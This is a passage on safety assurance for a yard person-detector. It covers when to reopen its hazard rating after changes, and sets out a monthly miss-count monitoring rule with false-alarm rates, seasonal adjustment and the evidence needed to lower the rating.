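Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair, after which engineers have to document the change and retest whatever it affects. Engineers should therefore reopen the yard detector's rating as soon as it gets new weights, a new detection threshold or a new camera, without waiting for failures. They should also reopen it when the detector is used at a new site or has a miss from a cause not listed in the worksheet.

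Detecting gradual changes requires a monitoring rule. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators as a known way to check whether the claims in a safety argument still hold during operation. In the yard, the indicator could be the number of misses in 1,000 randomly sampled encounters each month. At a miss rate of 0.4%, reviewers should find about 4. If the team reopens the rating at 10 or more misses, and misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.8% each month, or about one false alarm every ten years.

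Clustering makes false alarms more common. If the monthly counts vary twice as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, as Waymo's disengagements did, the probability of a false alarm rises to nearly 5% per month. The rule is also slow to detect a real increase. If the miss rate doubles to 0.8%, independent misses reach the threshold in about 28% of months, so the team would need three or four months on average to notice. The team can react sooner by adding up the excess over several months, or by labelling more recordings whenever an indicator that needs no labels, such as the detector's average confidence, changes suddenly.

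The team must adjust the expected number of misses for the season. Under the winter profile calculated earlier, the detector misses 0.88% of people, so 9 misses in a month would be normal even if the detector had not become worse in any condition. The team should therefore compare the miss rate in each condition with the rate expected for that condition.

If the team retrains the detector to fix the misses at the gate, one further miss there on a sunny afternoon would justify keeping the high occurrence rating. Lowering the rating takes much more evidence. The team needs 59 crossings in low sun without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector now misses fewer than 5% of people at the gate in those conditions. At one crossing per afternoon, that takes two months even if every afternoon is sunny, so the team will probably need volunteers to walk through the gate.
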